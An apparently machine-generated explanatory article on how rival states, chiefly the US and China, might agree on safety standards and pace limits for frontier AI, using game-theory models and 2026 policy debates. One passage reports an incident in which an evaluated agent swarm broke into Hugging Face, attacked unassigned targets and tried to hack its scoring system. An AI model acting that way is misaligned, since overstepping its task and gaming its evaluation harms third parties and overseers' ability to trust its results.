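# International agreement among rival states on the pace and safety of frontier AI

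## Rival states, frontier AI and the question of pace

An international agreement on frontier AI would bind rival states to shared rules on how fast the most capable AI systems advance and how safely companies build them. Campaigners called for a pause in AI development as early as 2023. In 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies backed a milder version and asked governments for help. When one of them argued for it at length in September, the American president and the Chinese foreign ministry both replied within two days, and neither welcomed it.

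### Who builds frontier AI, and why other states care

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work that produces their successors. A general-purpose model is a single system that people can use for many tasks, such as writing software, analysing data or finding security holes. As more capable models are developed, the term refers to different systems each year.

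The best-known frontier AI companies are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Their Chinese competitors include DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu. According to ABC Color's *EE.UU. y China chocan sobre la regulación de la IA* (2026), the Chinese firms compete through open models (which anyone may download and run), low prices and quick commercial roll-out. Models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 have come close to the best American systems, even though the United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China.

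A government that lets its companies take risks with AI exposes other countries to some of those risks. Accidents are the simplest case. AI agents, models that carry out long computer tasks with little supervision, work over the internet, so an agent that goes wrong in California can damage machines in Lagos. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), worried that within six to twelve months a badly behaved swarm of agents might seize the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

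Misuse crosses borders just as easily. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) argues that developers' safeguards, and how they test them, determine whether someone can use a model to build a biological weapon. People in other countries live with the result and have no say in those choices.

Military advantage differs because harm to others is partly the purpose. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) relayed reports in June 2026 that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, to work on offensive cyber operations, presumably against China and Iran. That same month the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those from allied countries, from its two newest models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended the models entirely for several weeks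 to comply, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers.

### Safety standards, pace rules and the terms around them

Rival states are states that fear each other's gains in power, as the United States and China do in AI. The United States keeps advanced chips from China. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, calls AI a new field of great-power rivalry and accuses the United States of using "national security" as a pretext for holding other countries back.

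Rivals can agree on two different kinds of rule. A safety standard is a shared rule on how developers test, secure, oversee or report on AI, and it leaves them free to work as fast as they like. Amodei's November essay proposes one, so far only for American law, that would require government agencies, or outside organisations they license, to test frontier models. A pace rule is a shared limit on how fast or how far anyone may advance AI capability, with a pause as the extreme case. Amodei also proposed a pace rule, a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones.

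A pace rule that sounds strict can delay AI progress only slightly. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) tested the waiting period using a model of AI progress that he and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had built. He generously assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement. In the model, the rule delayed the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both estimates have wide ranges.

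In practice the two kinds of rule overlap, since a company that must pass a test before it releases a model will usually release it later. Amodei's term "pacing" covers both. He means that companies should take enough time to make their models safe and that outsiders should confirm they have done so, not that training should halt.

Political scientists use the word regime for the principles, rules and procedures around which states' expectations converge on an issue. The United States, China and Britain, for instance, would have a regime for AI and biological weapons if each expected the others to test new models for such dangers before release and to report any failure. Those expectations might or might not rest on a treaty. Verification is how parties check whether others are keeping an agreement. Inspectors might, for example, count the chips in a data centre to judge whether its owner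 could be running a larger training job than the agreement allows.

### How pace became a diplomatic question in 2026

Amodei thought that slowing AI down made little sense in 2023. The models of that year were too weak to act as agents or to deceive anyone in a serious way, so researchers could have learned little about the dangers to come with the extra time. He gives two reasons for changing his mind. One is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build the next generation of models, which he thinks has made progress drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. The other is an incident in July.

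That month, a swarm of agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets online. According to Amodei, the agents attacked targets they had not been asked to attack and that were irrelevant to their task, sacrificed themselves to help the group succeed, and tried to hack the system that scored their performance. The attack injured nobody and did little economic damage. But he argued that a more capable swarm with equally bad aims could have caused a catastrophe, and that every frontier company should act as if the breach had been its own.

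On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the technical and governance tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

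The copy of 29 July had 1,171 signatures, and the programmer Simon Willison later reported 1,324. The signatories include Amodei, several of his co-founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the effort, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. None of the first twenty people listed works for a Chinese company.

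The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the statement does not call for a stop or a pause. The signatories named no limit, no event that should trigger the use of the tools, no government apart from the American one, and no consequence for a country that refuses to take part. Fortune found the wording careful and slightly vague, perhaps out of regard for the regulators who had just restricted the same companies' models. Vague wording probably also made it easier for competitors to sign, so a signature is weak evidence of what the signatory would accept. OpenAI's chief scientist signed, but the company's own statement was more reserved, saying that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

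Amodei went further on 12 September, with a three-step plan. First, each frontier company would bring in a team of outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, with roughly the same access as an employee. The team would report incidents and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, much as some regulators place supervisors inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step unilaterally. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of this agreement are legally difficult and need government support. Third, the United States and other democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible.

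That last step involves rival states. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* summarizes it most fully. Amodei would begin with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons and a duty to test powerful models before release for cyber, biological and alignment risks (alignment is how well a model's aims match its makers' intentions). A mutual "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement might follow. He thinks a full global pause is unlikely because it would be extremely difficult to verify.

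In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz praised Anthropic and OpenAI for letting evaluators in but judged that neither had given them the full access of an employee, partly because the companies have intellectual property to protect. If companies are reluctant to give full access to evaluators they invited, a state will presumably be much more reluctant to admit a rival's inspectors.

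Other company heads responded quickly. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised to take in evaluators as well. Musk endorsed the essay, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he said research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold new capabilities back from the public. A company that only held back capabilities could still use the withheld model to build the next one, which is the process that worries Amodei most.

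President Trump rejected the appeal the next day, and on 14 September Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering and confrontation would only disrupt the global governance of AI. The Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook". But Beijing did not deny the danger. Around the same time, Chen Yixin wrote that China must speed up its own system for preventing AI security risks and engage widely in international cooperation, according to Știrile ProTV's *China refuză să încetinească dezvoltarea IA și atacă liderii tech americani*. Later that month the two governments agreed on a hotline for AI incidents, which Amodei applauded in November.

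### Doubts about slowing down

Many people who take the dangers seriously still fear that a country that slows down will hand the lead to its rival. Trump told reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins" (ChinaTechNews, *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait*, 2026).

Amodei holds a similar view. He opposes any American slowdown that would let China overtake, and Anthropic has argued, in a paper on AI leadership in 2028, that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed while the United States keeps its advantage in compute, the chips and computing operations that train and run AI. As Alina Maria Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, his September essay therefore demanded that Washington sell China neither powerful AI chips nor the machines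 that make them, and that it crack down on smuggling and on remote use of data centres abroad. He reasons that a wider lead over the next three to five years would leave both sides more room to negotiate limits later.

To Beijing, that looks like a reason to refuse. The Global Times accused Amodei of a hidden agenda to strangle Chinese development, widen the gap, and only then negotiate a slowdown. ABC Color observed that his own text supports this reading, which is hard to dispute. If a state expects its rival to pull further ahead before asking for restraint, it has good reason to catch up first.

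The fear of losing the lead to China carries more weight the longer a slowdown would have to last. Amodei believes that an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk. On that estimate, the American lead might cover a good part of the time needed, and thezvi thinks the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Lifland believes the work needs many years, far longer than the lead, so some agreement with China is probably unavoidable. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that Washington is serious, and would resume as slowly as he could if negotiations failed. Nobody has the evidence to settle which estimate is more accurate. On either one, the fear is a reason not to slow down alone. It would be a much weaker reason if China slowed down too, unless China only pretended to do so.

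Others doubt that the danger justifies slowing down. Trump said that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen". The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, raises more careful doubts in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. Fist, Khan and colleagues accept that there is evidence of rapid progress towards automated AI research, but find it less clear how far this will speed up capabilities or create severe risks. They are not certain that the benefits of pacing exceed the harm, especially if governments regulate badly. They would still prepare for a slowdown, including by funding verification technology, because without preparation the kind they favour would be impossible if it were ever needed.

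Delaying useful AI has a real downside, which Amodei acknowledges. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and a delay may mean that more people die in the same way. But most Americans are more concerned that AI is moving too quickly. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) quotes an Associated Press-NORC poll in which 64% of Americans thought that AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the speed was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. Politicians may see a chance to win votes by responding to this concern, but the poll doesn't measure how dangerous AI is.

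Altman wrote that the companies will need their government's help with international coordination. But their government has no higher authority to turn to when it deals with Beijing. Amodei, who compared the situation to the Cold War arms race, told CBS that the two sides ought to work together but that he was not very optimistic that they would. This leaves open the question of who or what could make rivals agree and keep their word.

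## Shared standards and limits on pace as different bargaining problems

Whether an agreement between rivals needs enforcement depends on what it covers. If the United States and China adopted a common format for reporting AI incidents, neither would gain by dropping it, so it could last for years without inspectors or penalties. If they agreed to slow AI development, each would immediately have a reason to cheat.

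Arthur Stein's *Coordination and collaboration* (1982), an article on why states form regimes, explains the difference. Sometimes states all want to avoid a bad outcome, such as a collision between aircraft, and need only coordinate on one of several ways to avoid it. At other times they all want the same outcome but each is tempted to undermine it, so they need what Stein calls collaboration, a more formal arrangement with ways to monitor cheating and ensure compliance.

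The small games below use invented payoffs to illustrate the difference. A higher number means an outcome the state prefers. Each state chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, and wants the highest payoff for itself. The games leave out repeated play and relative gains (what a state gains compared with its rival), both of which matter between great powers.

### Choosing between two versions of a standard

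Suppose that American and Chinese agencies both want to test new models for the same dangers. If they use the same protocol, each can interpret the other's results. But each would prefer its own protocol, because its testers already know it and its companies have planned around it. With the American payoff listed first, the payoffs are (3, 2) if both use the American protocol, (2, 3) if both use the Chinese one, and (0, 0) if they use different protocols.

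| | China uses the American protocol | China uses the Chinese protocol |
|---|---|---|
| **The US uses the American protocol** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **The US uses the Chinese protocol** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Once both states use the American protocol, China's payoff would fall from 2 to 0 if it switched back to its own, so it stays. The same holds for the United States if both use the Chinese protocol. Game theorists call a set of choices an equilibrium when nobody can do better by changing their own choice alone, and this game has two. Stein describes such regimes as self-enforcing, meaning that a state that leaves hurts itself at once, even if nobody responds. In a wider sense, the term also covers agreements that states keep because they fear how others would respond. A state has nothing to gain here from cheating in secret. It might leave openly to force a switch to its own protocol, but it would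 be worse off until the other side gave in.

The hard part is agreeing on a protocol. Suppose the United States insists on its own with probability x. China then expects a payoff of 2x if it gives in and 3(1 − x) if it insists on its own. These are equal when x is 0.6, and the same calculation applies to the United States. If each side insists 60% of the time, they settle on the same protocol in only 48% of cases, and each expects a payoff of 1.2. Either would have done better by accepting the other's protocol at the start, for a payoff of 2.

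States have often agreed on shared standards. Stein's *Why Nations Cooperate* (1990), which contains a longer version of the article, gives the example of air traffic control. Pilots may speak any language that the controller shares, but every control centre must have English speakers on duty. Western European countries also adopted a common railway gauge. Neither arrangement needs much policing.

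Power strongly influences whose version wins. Stephen Krasner, in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), studied broadcasting, the radio spectrum, telecommunications and satellite observation of other countries. He found that governments were arguing over points on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes at which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses, rather than trying to escape an outcome that was bad for everyone. In the game above, 3, 2 and 2, 3 are both on this frontier. The governments' interests and relative power explained which point they reached, and on some issues they formed no regime at all.

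Farrell (2024), in *How the Battle of the Sexes sheds light*, recalls a similar argument by the political scientist Jack Knight, who used games of this type to argue that power matters more to the origin of social rules than most economists think. To see why, suppose that many other countries already test to the American protocol, so the United States gets 1 rather than 0 when China refuses to match. China knows that the United States now loses less by holding out.

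Amodei's plan to settle standards among democracies first would have a similar effect, because China would then have to choose between accepting their rules and having no shared rules. Stein calls this preemption, and it works well if the other side has not also committed itself to a standard. If China has by then built its own bloc around its own protocol, the two sides could end up with no common standard.

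### The temptation to race

A limit on pace creates a different bargaining problem. If both states slow down, each gets a payoff of 3. If one races while the other slows down, the racer gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1.

If China slows down, the United States gets a payoff of 5 from racing and 3 from slowing down. If China races, the United States gets 1 from racing and 0 from slowing down. Racing is better in both cases, and China faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 1 when they could each have had 3. In this prisoner's dilemma, mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, unlike a shared protocol, because either side could raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by breaking the agreement.

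Many people see AI as a prisoner's dilemma. In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied the label to both companies and countries. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal study of states' duty to regulate AI, also uses the label and describes the dilemma as a basic barrier to cooperation where no third party can enforce an agreement.

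An agreement to escape the dilemma must define cheating explicitly, make sure it is observable, and specify how each side will monitor the other. Stein gives the example of the SALT agreements, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear missiles. A pace rule for AI would have to meet the same requirements, and even defining cheating is difficult. Inspectors can count chips, but a government could also race by finding better ways to use the chips it already has.

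The prisoner's dilemma may even be too hopeful a description, since it assumes that both sides would rather slow down together than race together. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which, in a single round, two players who both develop AI unsafely get 2 each, while two who both develop it safely get 1 each. Game theorists call this Deadlock, and the players would gain nothing by agreeing to develop AI safely. However, when risk builds up over the whole race, two safe players expect 59 each, and two unsafe players expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster. Mutual safety is therefore better once the chance of disaster passes about 13%.

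President Trump's public position is that winning is what counts and that the feared dangers won't happen. This seems to fit Deadlock at least as well as a prisoner's dilemma. A government that believes both claims would see no benefit in a limit on pace, no matter how well inspectors could verify it.

### How a chance of disaster changes the game

Now suppose that any racing, by one state or both, has a probability q of ending in a disaster worth −5 to each of them. The payoffs for racing become averages over the good and the bad result:

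- A state that races alone expects 5(1 − q) − 5q, which is 5 − 10q.
- A state that slows down alone expects 0(1 − q) − 5q, which is −5q.
- If both race, each expects 1(1 − q) − 5q, which is 1 − 6q.

Mutual restraint still brings 3, because nobody is racing. The table gives a state's payoffs for three values of q.

| | q = 0 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 5 | 4 | 2 |
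| It slows down alone | 0 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Both race | 1 | 0.4 | −0.8 |

Racing against a restrained rival is better than slowing down only if 5 − 10q is more than 3, so q must be below 0.2. Above that, a state that trusts its rival to slow down prefers to slow down as well. But if the rival races, racing still has a higher payoff than slowing down alone (1 − 6q against −5q) unless disaster is certain. The game now has two equilibria: both states slow down, or both race. This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt or trust dilemma. Both states prefer that both slow down, but each needs enough confidence that the other will.

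How confident a state must be that its rival will slow down depends on q. Take q = 0.3 and let p be the probability that the rival slows down. Slowing down then yields 3p − 1.5(1 − p), or 4.5p − 1.5, on average, and racing yields 2p − 0.8(1 − p), or 2.8p − 0.8. Slowing down is better on average when 1.7p is more than 0.7, which means p must be above about 41%. If q were 0.25, a state would need 60% confidence in its rival, and if q were 0.5, only 14%.

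The disaster's severity matters as much as its probability. If the disaster were valued at −15 instead of −5, racing against a restrained rival would stop being the better choice at a 10% risk rather than 20%.

Several writers believe that AI already belongs in this category. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) is so dangerous that it is a trust dilemma, in which cooperation is strategically sound as well as desirable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) arrives at the same structure by assigning a payoff of 3 to a state that races alone and 5 to each of two states that cooperate, because even the winner of a race would face substantial risks. These payoffs are judgments about the danger, so a government that thinks the danger is small would have no reason to accept them.

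A state that races alone may also fail to win. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) works through a case in which the risk of catastrophe is at least 10% and winning is worth at most 1.5. If cooperation is worth 1 and losing is worth 0, a state that cheats breaks even when its chance of winning, times 0.9, times 1.5, equals 1. It would therefore need to be at least about 74% sure of winning for cheating to make sense. Few governments could be that confident when their rival's models are only slightly behind.

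An assurance game is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma, but states can still fail to cooperate. Stein thinks states will settle on the outcome they all prefer if each knows what the others want, and that they need at most a treaty that reassures them, as extradition treaties do. He also notes that a state that only wants to avoid its worst outcome may choose differently. At q = 0.3, the worst result is −1.5 for slowing down and −0.8 for racing, so a very cautious government would race.

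These figures are based on the assumption that two racers are no more dangerous than one, which may make racing look more attractive than it is. If each racer added an independent 30% chance of disaster, the chance that at least one caused a disaster would be 51%, and two racers would expect about −2.1 each. A state that slowed down while its rival raced would still expect −1.5. Each state would then do best to slow down whatever its rival did, and the two would need no agreement.

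In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find all three situations in a much richer model. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed, and disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety. When the firms respond only to their current positions, low risk leads to racing, high risk leads to pacing, and either can happen in between. Faster safety research favours pacing, though it doesn't rule out a race. The players are profit-maximizing firms, but Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

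### When governments disagree about the danger

If shared fear can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, persuading governments of the danger may help secure a pace rule as much as designing penalties would. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint about a moratorium on superintelligence. In their model, the decision depends on the perceived cost of losing control, which they believe is rising. But much of their evidence consists of open letters and opinion polls, which reveal little about what leaders in Washington and Beijing believe.

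The two governments may well hold different beliefs. Suppose Washington puts q at 0.1 and Beijing puts it at 0.3. Washington will race whatever Beijing does, because racing gives it 4 rather than 3 if Beijing slows down, and 0.4 rather than −0.5 if Beijing races. Beijing would prefer to slow down if Washington did too, but if it can predict Washington's choice it will also race, accepting −0.8 rather than −1.5, so one sceptical government is enough to produce a race. Stein notes that a regime for such cases must make unequal demands, restraining the state that would race regardless and reassuring the one that would not.

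A lead in capability can create a similar imbalance. Roussel and colleagues find that the temptation to race is greatest when the two states are nearly level, which partly supports Amodei's wish for a wider American lead. But they also find conditions in which the front-runner pauses while the laggard keeps racing because it sees a small chance to overtake. A wider lead could therefore make the United States, but not China, more willing to slow down.

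Governments can also misstate what they believe. Every state in these games gains when its rival slows down, whatever it plans to do itself. A government that intends to race therefore has reason to sound frightened, so that its rival expects restraint and eases off. A truly frightened government may hide its fear to win concessions for slowing down. China's foreign ministry and its minister of state security made differing statements in September 2026, and outsiders can't tell from the statements alone which better reflects Chinese policy.

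Evidence that both sides can check is more useful. In the middle of the nineteenth century, as Stein recounts, countries had very different quarantine rules and used them to compete with one another. Scientists then identified the microbes behind diseases such as cholera and learned that mosquitoes spread yellow fever, which gave governments a basis for agreeing on quarantine rules. A common test protocol might do something similar for AI, since two governments that run the same tests have fewer grounds for disputing the results. The comparison is limited because doctors had many outbreaks to study, whereas nobody has observed the kind of AI disaster that a pace rule would prevent. Also, a test showing that a model is good at breaking into power grids would make the model look more valuable to an army as well as more dangerous.

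### Rules that raise both problems

*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of scenarios for testing AI models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas, the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts and standard-setting as coordination. A single rule can involve more than one of these games, so a proposal's name may not show which bargaining problems it raises. Holzinger argues in *Common Goods, Matrix Games and Institutional Response* that different features of a shared good, and of the setting in which people provide it, create different problems that call for different institutions.

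A good way to tell the two problems apart is to ask whether a government would want to break the rule in secret. A government has no reason to secretly use the wrong format for an incident report, but it might well want to hide the incident, so a duty to report needs checks that a common format doesn't.

A test that companies must run before releasing a model is a harder case. Choosing the protocol is a coordination problem, but the test also delays the release. A government that quietly lets its companies skip it gains the benefits of an earlier release but loses any protection the test would have given. The government has its own reasons to insist on the test if an unsafe model would mostly harm its own country, but much less reason if the harm would mostly fall abroad or the model is for the army. The temptation to skip the test also grows with the delay, so a test that takes three months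 needs far more policing than one that takes three days.

Testing before release may make a pace rule harder to keep. Fudenberg and Koh examine a case in which firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them. The longer the lag between developing a capability and deploying it, the bigger the lead a firm can build before its rival responds, and the more attractive it becomes to break away. A test that keeps finished models out of sight for months would lengthen that lag, unless the testers told the other side what they had found.

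Security rules can also fail because one country would be better off without them. Suppose an agreement required every developer to protect its models against theft by foreign spies, at a cost that only rich laboratories could bear. The rule might be worth 3 to the country with rich laboratories and −1 to the other, which would get 0 by staying out. The poorer country would therefore prefer no agreement, whereas in a dispute over two acceptable versions, both countries would prefer either version to none. The richer country could offer money or equipment worth 2, which would leave each with 1. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) discusses changing payoffs in this way as a general strategy for making cooperation more likely. Such an offer would be awkward here because the equipment might include the chips that Washington refuses to sell to China.

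Without such help, the rule in effect limits the pace of only the poorer country. Bank regulators face a milder form of this problem when a common capital requirement costs some countries' banks more than others'. Exclusion can also undo a standard that once worked, as happened with the radio spectrum. For decades countries claimed free frequencies and registered them, an arrangement that Stein calls "coordination for the powerful". As the airwaves filled up, newer states found little space left. Some came to prefer interference to staying off the air, hoping that the other broadcaster would give up, and they demanded that governments plan the allocation of frequencies together. Similarly, a laboratory that can't afford to follow the security rule can publish its models for anyone to download, which would weaken the protection that the rule was supposed to provide.

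## When a promise of restraint holds between rivals

A state that breaks a promise to its rival will usually have to deal with that rival again. In the last section's prisoner's dilemma, each state chose only once, so neither could punish the other for cheating. If the United States and China chose again every few months whether to slow down or race, each could respond to the other's cheating by racing too. An agreement on pace could then hold without a higher authority to enforce it, if both governments care enough about the future and neither can win by cheating before the other responds.

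### How repetition can sustain restraint

The payoffs are still 5 for racing alone (T, for temptation), 3 each for slowing down together (R, for reward) and 1 each for racing together (P, for punishment). The new element is δ (delta), the weight a government puts on a payoff one period from now compared with the same payoff today. With a δ of 0.9, a payoff of 10 in the next period is worth 9 now. Governments have a low δ if they are impatient or think the contest will soon be over.

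Suppose both states slow down until one sees the other race, and from then on both race for ever. The two choices are worth:

- Keeping the agreement: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ).
- Cheating: 5 + δ + δ² + …, which adds up to 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both by 1 − δ turns them into averages per period. Keeping the agreement averages 3, and cheating averages 5(1 − δ) + δ, or 5 − 4δ. A state therefore does at least as well by keeping the agreement when δ is 0.5 or more. In general, the condition is:

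δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

The numerator is what a state gains at first by cheating, here 2. The denominator is how far its payoff falls once the other side responds, here 4. The agreement is harder to keep when cheating gains more, and easier to keep when a race would leave both sides worse off. If each period of racing carried the 10% risk of disaster from the earlier table, T would fall to 4 and P to 0.4, and a δ of 0.28 would be enough to sustain the agreement.

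The threat to race is believable because a government whose rival is racing does better by joining in than by holding back alone. But two patient governments will race if each expects the other to, so meeting the condition makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it.

### Hidden cheating and decisive breakouts

So far a cheat has had one period before its rival noticed. If cheating stays hidden for n periods, the cheat collects 5 in each of them and 1 in every period after that. Its average becomes 5(1 − δⁿ) + δⁿ, or 5 − 4δⁿ, and the condition for restraint becomes:

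δⁿ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 0.5

With four hidden periods, δ must be at least the fourth root of 0.5, about 0.84. This means a payoff on the day of discovery must be worth at least half as much as the same payoff today. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, derives the same condition for continuous time, with a detection lag in place of n. He points out that states would have no enforcement problem if they could detect and answer cheating instantly.

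A breakout, a secret or sudden advance past the agreed limit, raises a worse possibility. Suppose it wins for good with probability d, so that the cheat gets 5 in every later period and the other side can never punish it. With probability 1 − d it fails to win, and both race from then on. The cheat's average is 5(1 − δ) + δ[5d + (1 − d)], which simplifies to 5 − 4δ(1 − d). Restraint therefore requires:

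δ(1 − d) ≥ 0.5

If d is 0.3, δ must be at least 0.71. Once d passes 0.5, δ would have to exceed 1, so even a government that cared about the distant future as much as the present would cheat. When both problems are present, the condition is δⁿ(1 − d) ≥ 0.5, and the table gives the lowest δ that satisfies it.

| Periods before the other side responds | d = 0 | d = 0.2 | d = 0.4 | d = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
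| 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.83 | impossible |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.91 | impossible |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.96 | impossible |

Better inspection moves an agreement up the table, but it can't move one out of the last column unless it also catches breakouts before they become decisive. A country that breaks a trade agreement will still want to sell goods to its partners next year, but Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" implies that the winner of the AI contest would need nobody. That amounts to a claim that d is high.

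### Gains that a rival could turn into power

The calculations above assume that each state cares only about its own payoff. Joseph Grieco, in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988), objected that this ignores states' greatest fear, that a partner who gains more from a deal may later become an enemy. A government may therefore refuse a deal that benefits it if the deal benefits its rival more. He described a state's satisfaction as its own payoff minus k times the amount by which the other side's payoff exceeds its own, where k is higher when the other side is more threatening.

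A pace rule might be worth 4 to the United States and 2 to China, when a race would give each 1. If k is the weight China puts on the gap between the two payoffs, it values the rule at 2 − 2k. Once k is above 0.5, China prefers the race, even though the rule would double its own payoff. An equal split of 3 and 3 avoids this problem, but concern for relative gains also makes cheating more attractive, because a lone racer values its rival's loss as well as its own gain. The payoff from racing alone, T, becomes 5 + 5k. With k at 1, the weight on future payoffs, δ, needed to sustain even the equal split rises from 0.5 to 0.78.

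Robert Powell replied in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) that relative gains can matter even to states that don't value them for their own sake. The states in his model want only to do well themselves, but they can attack each other. If the expected losses from fighting are low enough to make war a real option, a state that gains less now may suffer for it later, and cooperation breaks down. If those losses are too high for war to be worth fighting, the same states can accept unequal gains. Duncan Snidal argued in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that relative gains quickly become less of an obstacle to cooperation as the number of states grows. When there are many rivals, two that cooperate both gain on the rest, and one that refuses falls behind. Snidal's argument is of limited help with frontier AI, where the United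 States and China are each other's main rivals.

Powell's reply raises the question of whether a state could use an AI lead against a nuclear-armed rival. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that even AI with human-level abilities across the board would be unlikely to let a country destroy a well-protected nuclear arsenal or block every nuclear attack. A disarming strike would require thousands of steps to go right with no chance to test them together, and the defender could add decoys or move its weapons. North Korea deters invasion by far larger economies in this way. Fearon concludes that the first country to get such AI would have only limited power to coerce the United States or China, although it might seize marginal territory or gain a temporary advantage in conventional war.

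If he is right, d is probably well below what people who talk of winning believe. But Karl Mueller argues in the same collection that leaders' expectations about AI matter more for stability than its actual effects. A government convinced that d is 0.6 would cheat even if the true figure were 0.1, so a shared understanding of what AI can't do might support a pace rule as much as inspectors would.

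### Why patience makes terms harder to agree

Stein separated the problem of choosing an agreement from the problem of enforcing it. Fearon argued in 1998 that states almost always face both. There are many ways to write a treaty, and the parties must settle on one before they can enforce it.

He models the first stage as a war of attrition. Two states each prefer a different deal, both would accept either, and each holds out in the hope that the other will give in. Meanwhile both bear the costs of having no agreement. If neither gives in at once, the expected delay is:

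(x − y) / r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]

x and y are what the first state would get from its better and worse deal, c₁ and c₂ are each state's yearly costs of having no agreement, and r is the rate at which states discount the future. A patient state has a low r, just as it has a high δ. Suppose one deal splits the benefits 60–40 and the other 40–60, and having no agreement costs each side 0.5 a year. With r at 5%, the expected delay is 2.2 years. With r at 1%, it is about 11 years, because the better deal would bring benefits for so long that it is worth waiting for. With an 80–20 split, the delay at 5% would be 8.6 years.

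The patience that sustains an agreement can therefore prevent states from reaching it. Fearon thinks this helps to explain the early Cold War arms competition. For AI, it suggests that a permanent regime would be harder to negotiate than a short pause. Negotiators would have less to fight over if an agreement lapsed after two years, but a state would also lose less by cheating.

Enforcement also limits which terms are worth proposing. The state with the worse terms gains more from cheating, so if a deal gave the United States a payoff of 4 and China a payoff of 2, China would need a δ of 0.75 to keep it and the United States only 0.25. A government less worried by a race can also hold out for better terms, since it loses less without a deal.

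States that expect to be unable to enforce any deal have no reason to bargain seriously, and either side may agree to terms it does not intend to keep. A quick agreement on the pace of AI could therefore be a bad sign. Slow and bitter talks might mean that both sides expect the result to bind them.

### How long a pause could last

Even a pause that both sides observe may become harder to enforce over time. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Li Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, uses a model of two AI powers to explain why. He built the model to test proposals such as the AI Futures Project's plan for a five-year pause.

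The model has a leader and a follower, and begins when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning. At full speed, the leader would need another 18 months to build an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower is six months behind. It advances both through its own research and by picking up the leader's ideas. Picking up ideas closes about 11% of the remaining gap each month and at first supplies 81% of the follower's progress. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to pick up, so it needs 12 months to catch up rather than six.

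When both sides pause, the leader keeps its 12-month lead. If the follower secretly resumed, the leader would have those 12 months to find out and restart, a period Gan calls the response window.

He then gives each government payoffs. Survival is worth 1 and control of the outcome is worth 4, which two racers expect to share equally. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The payoffs follow:

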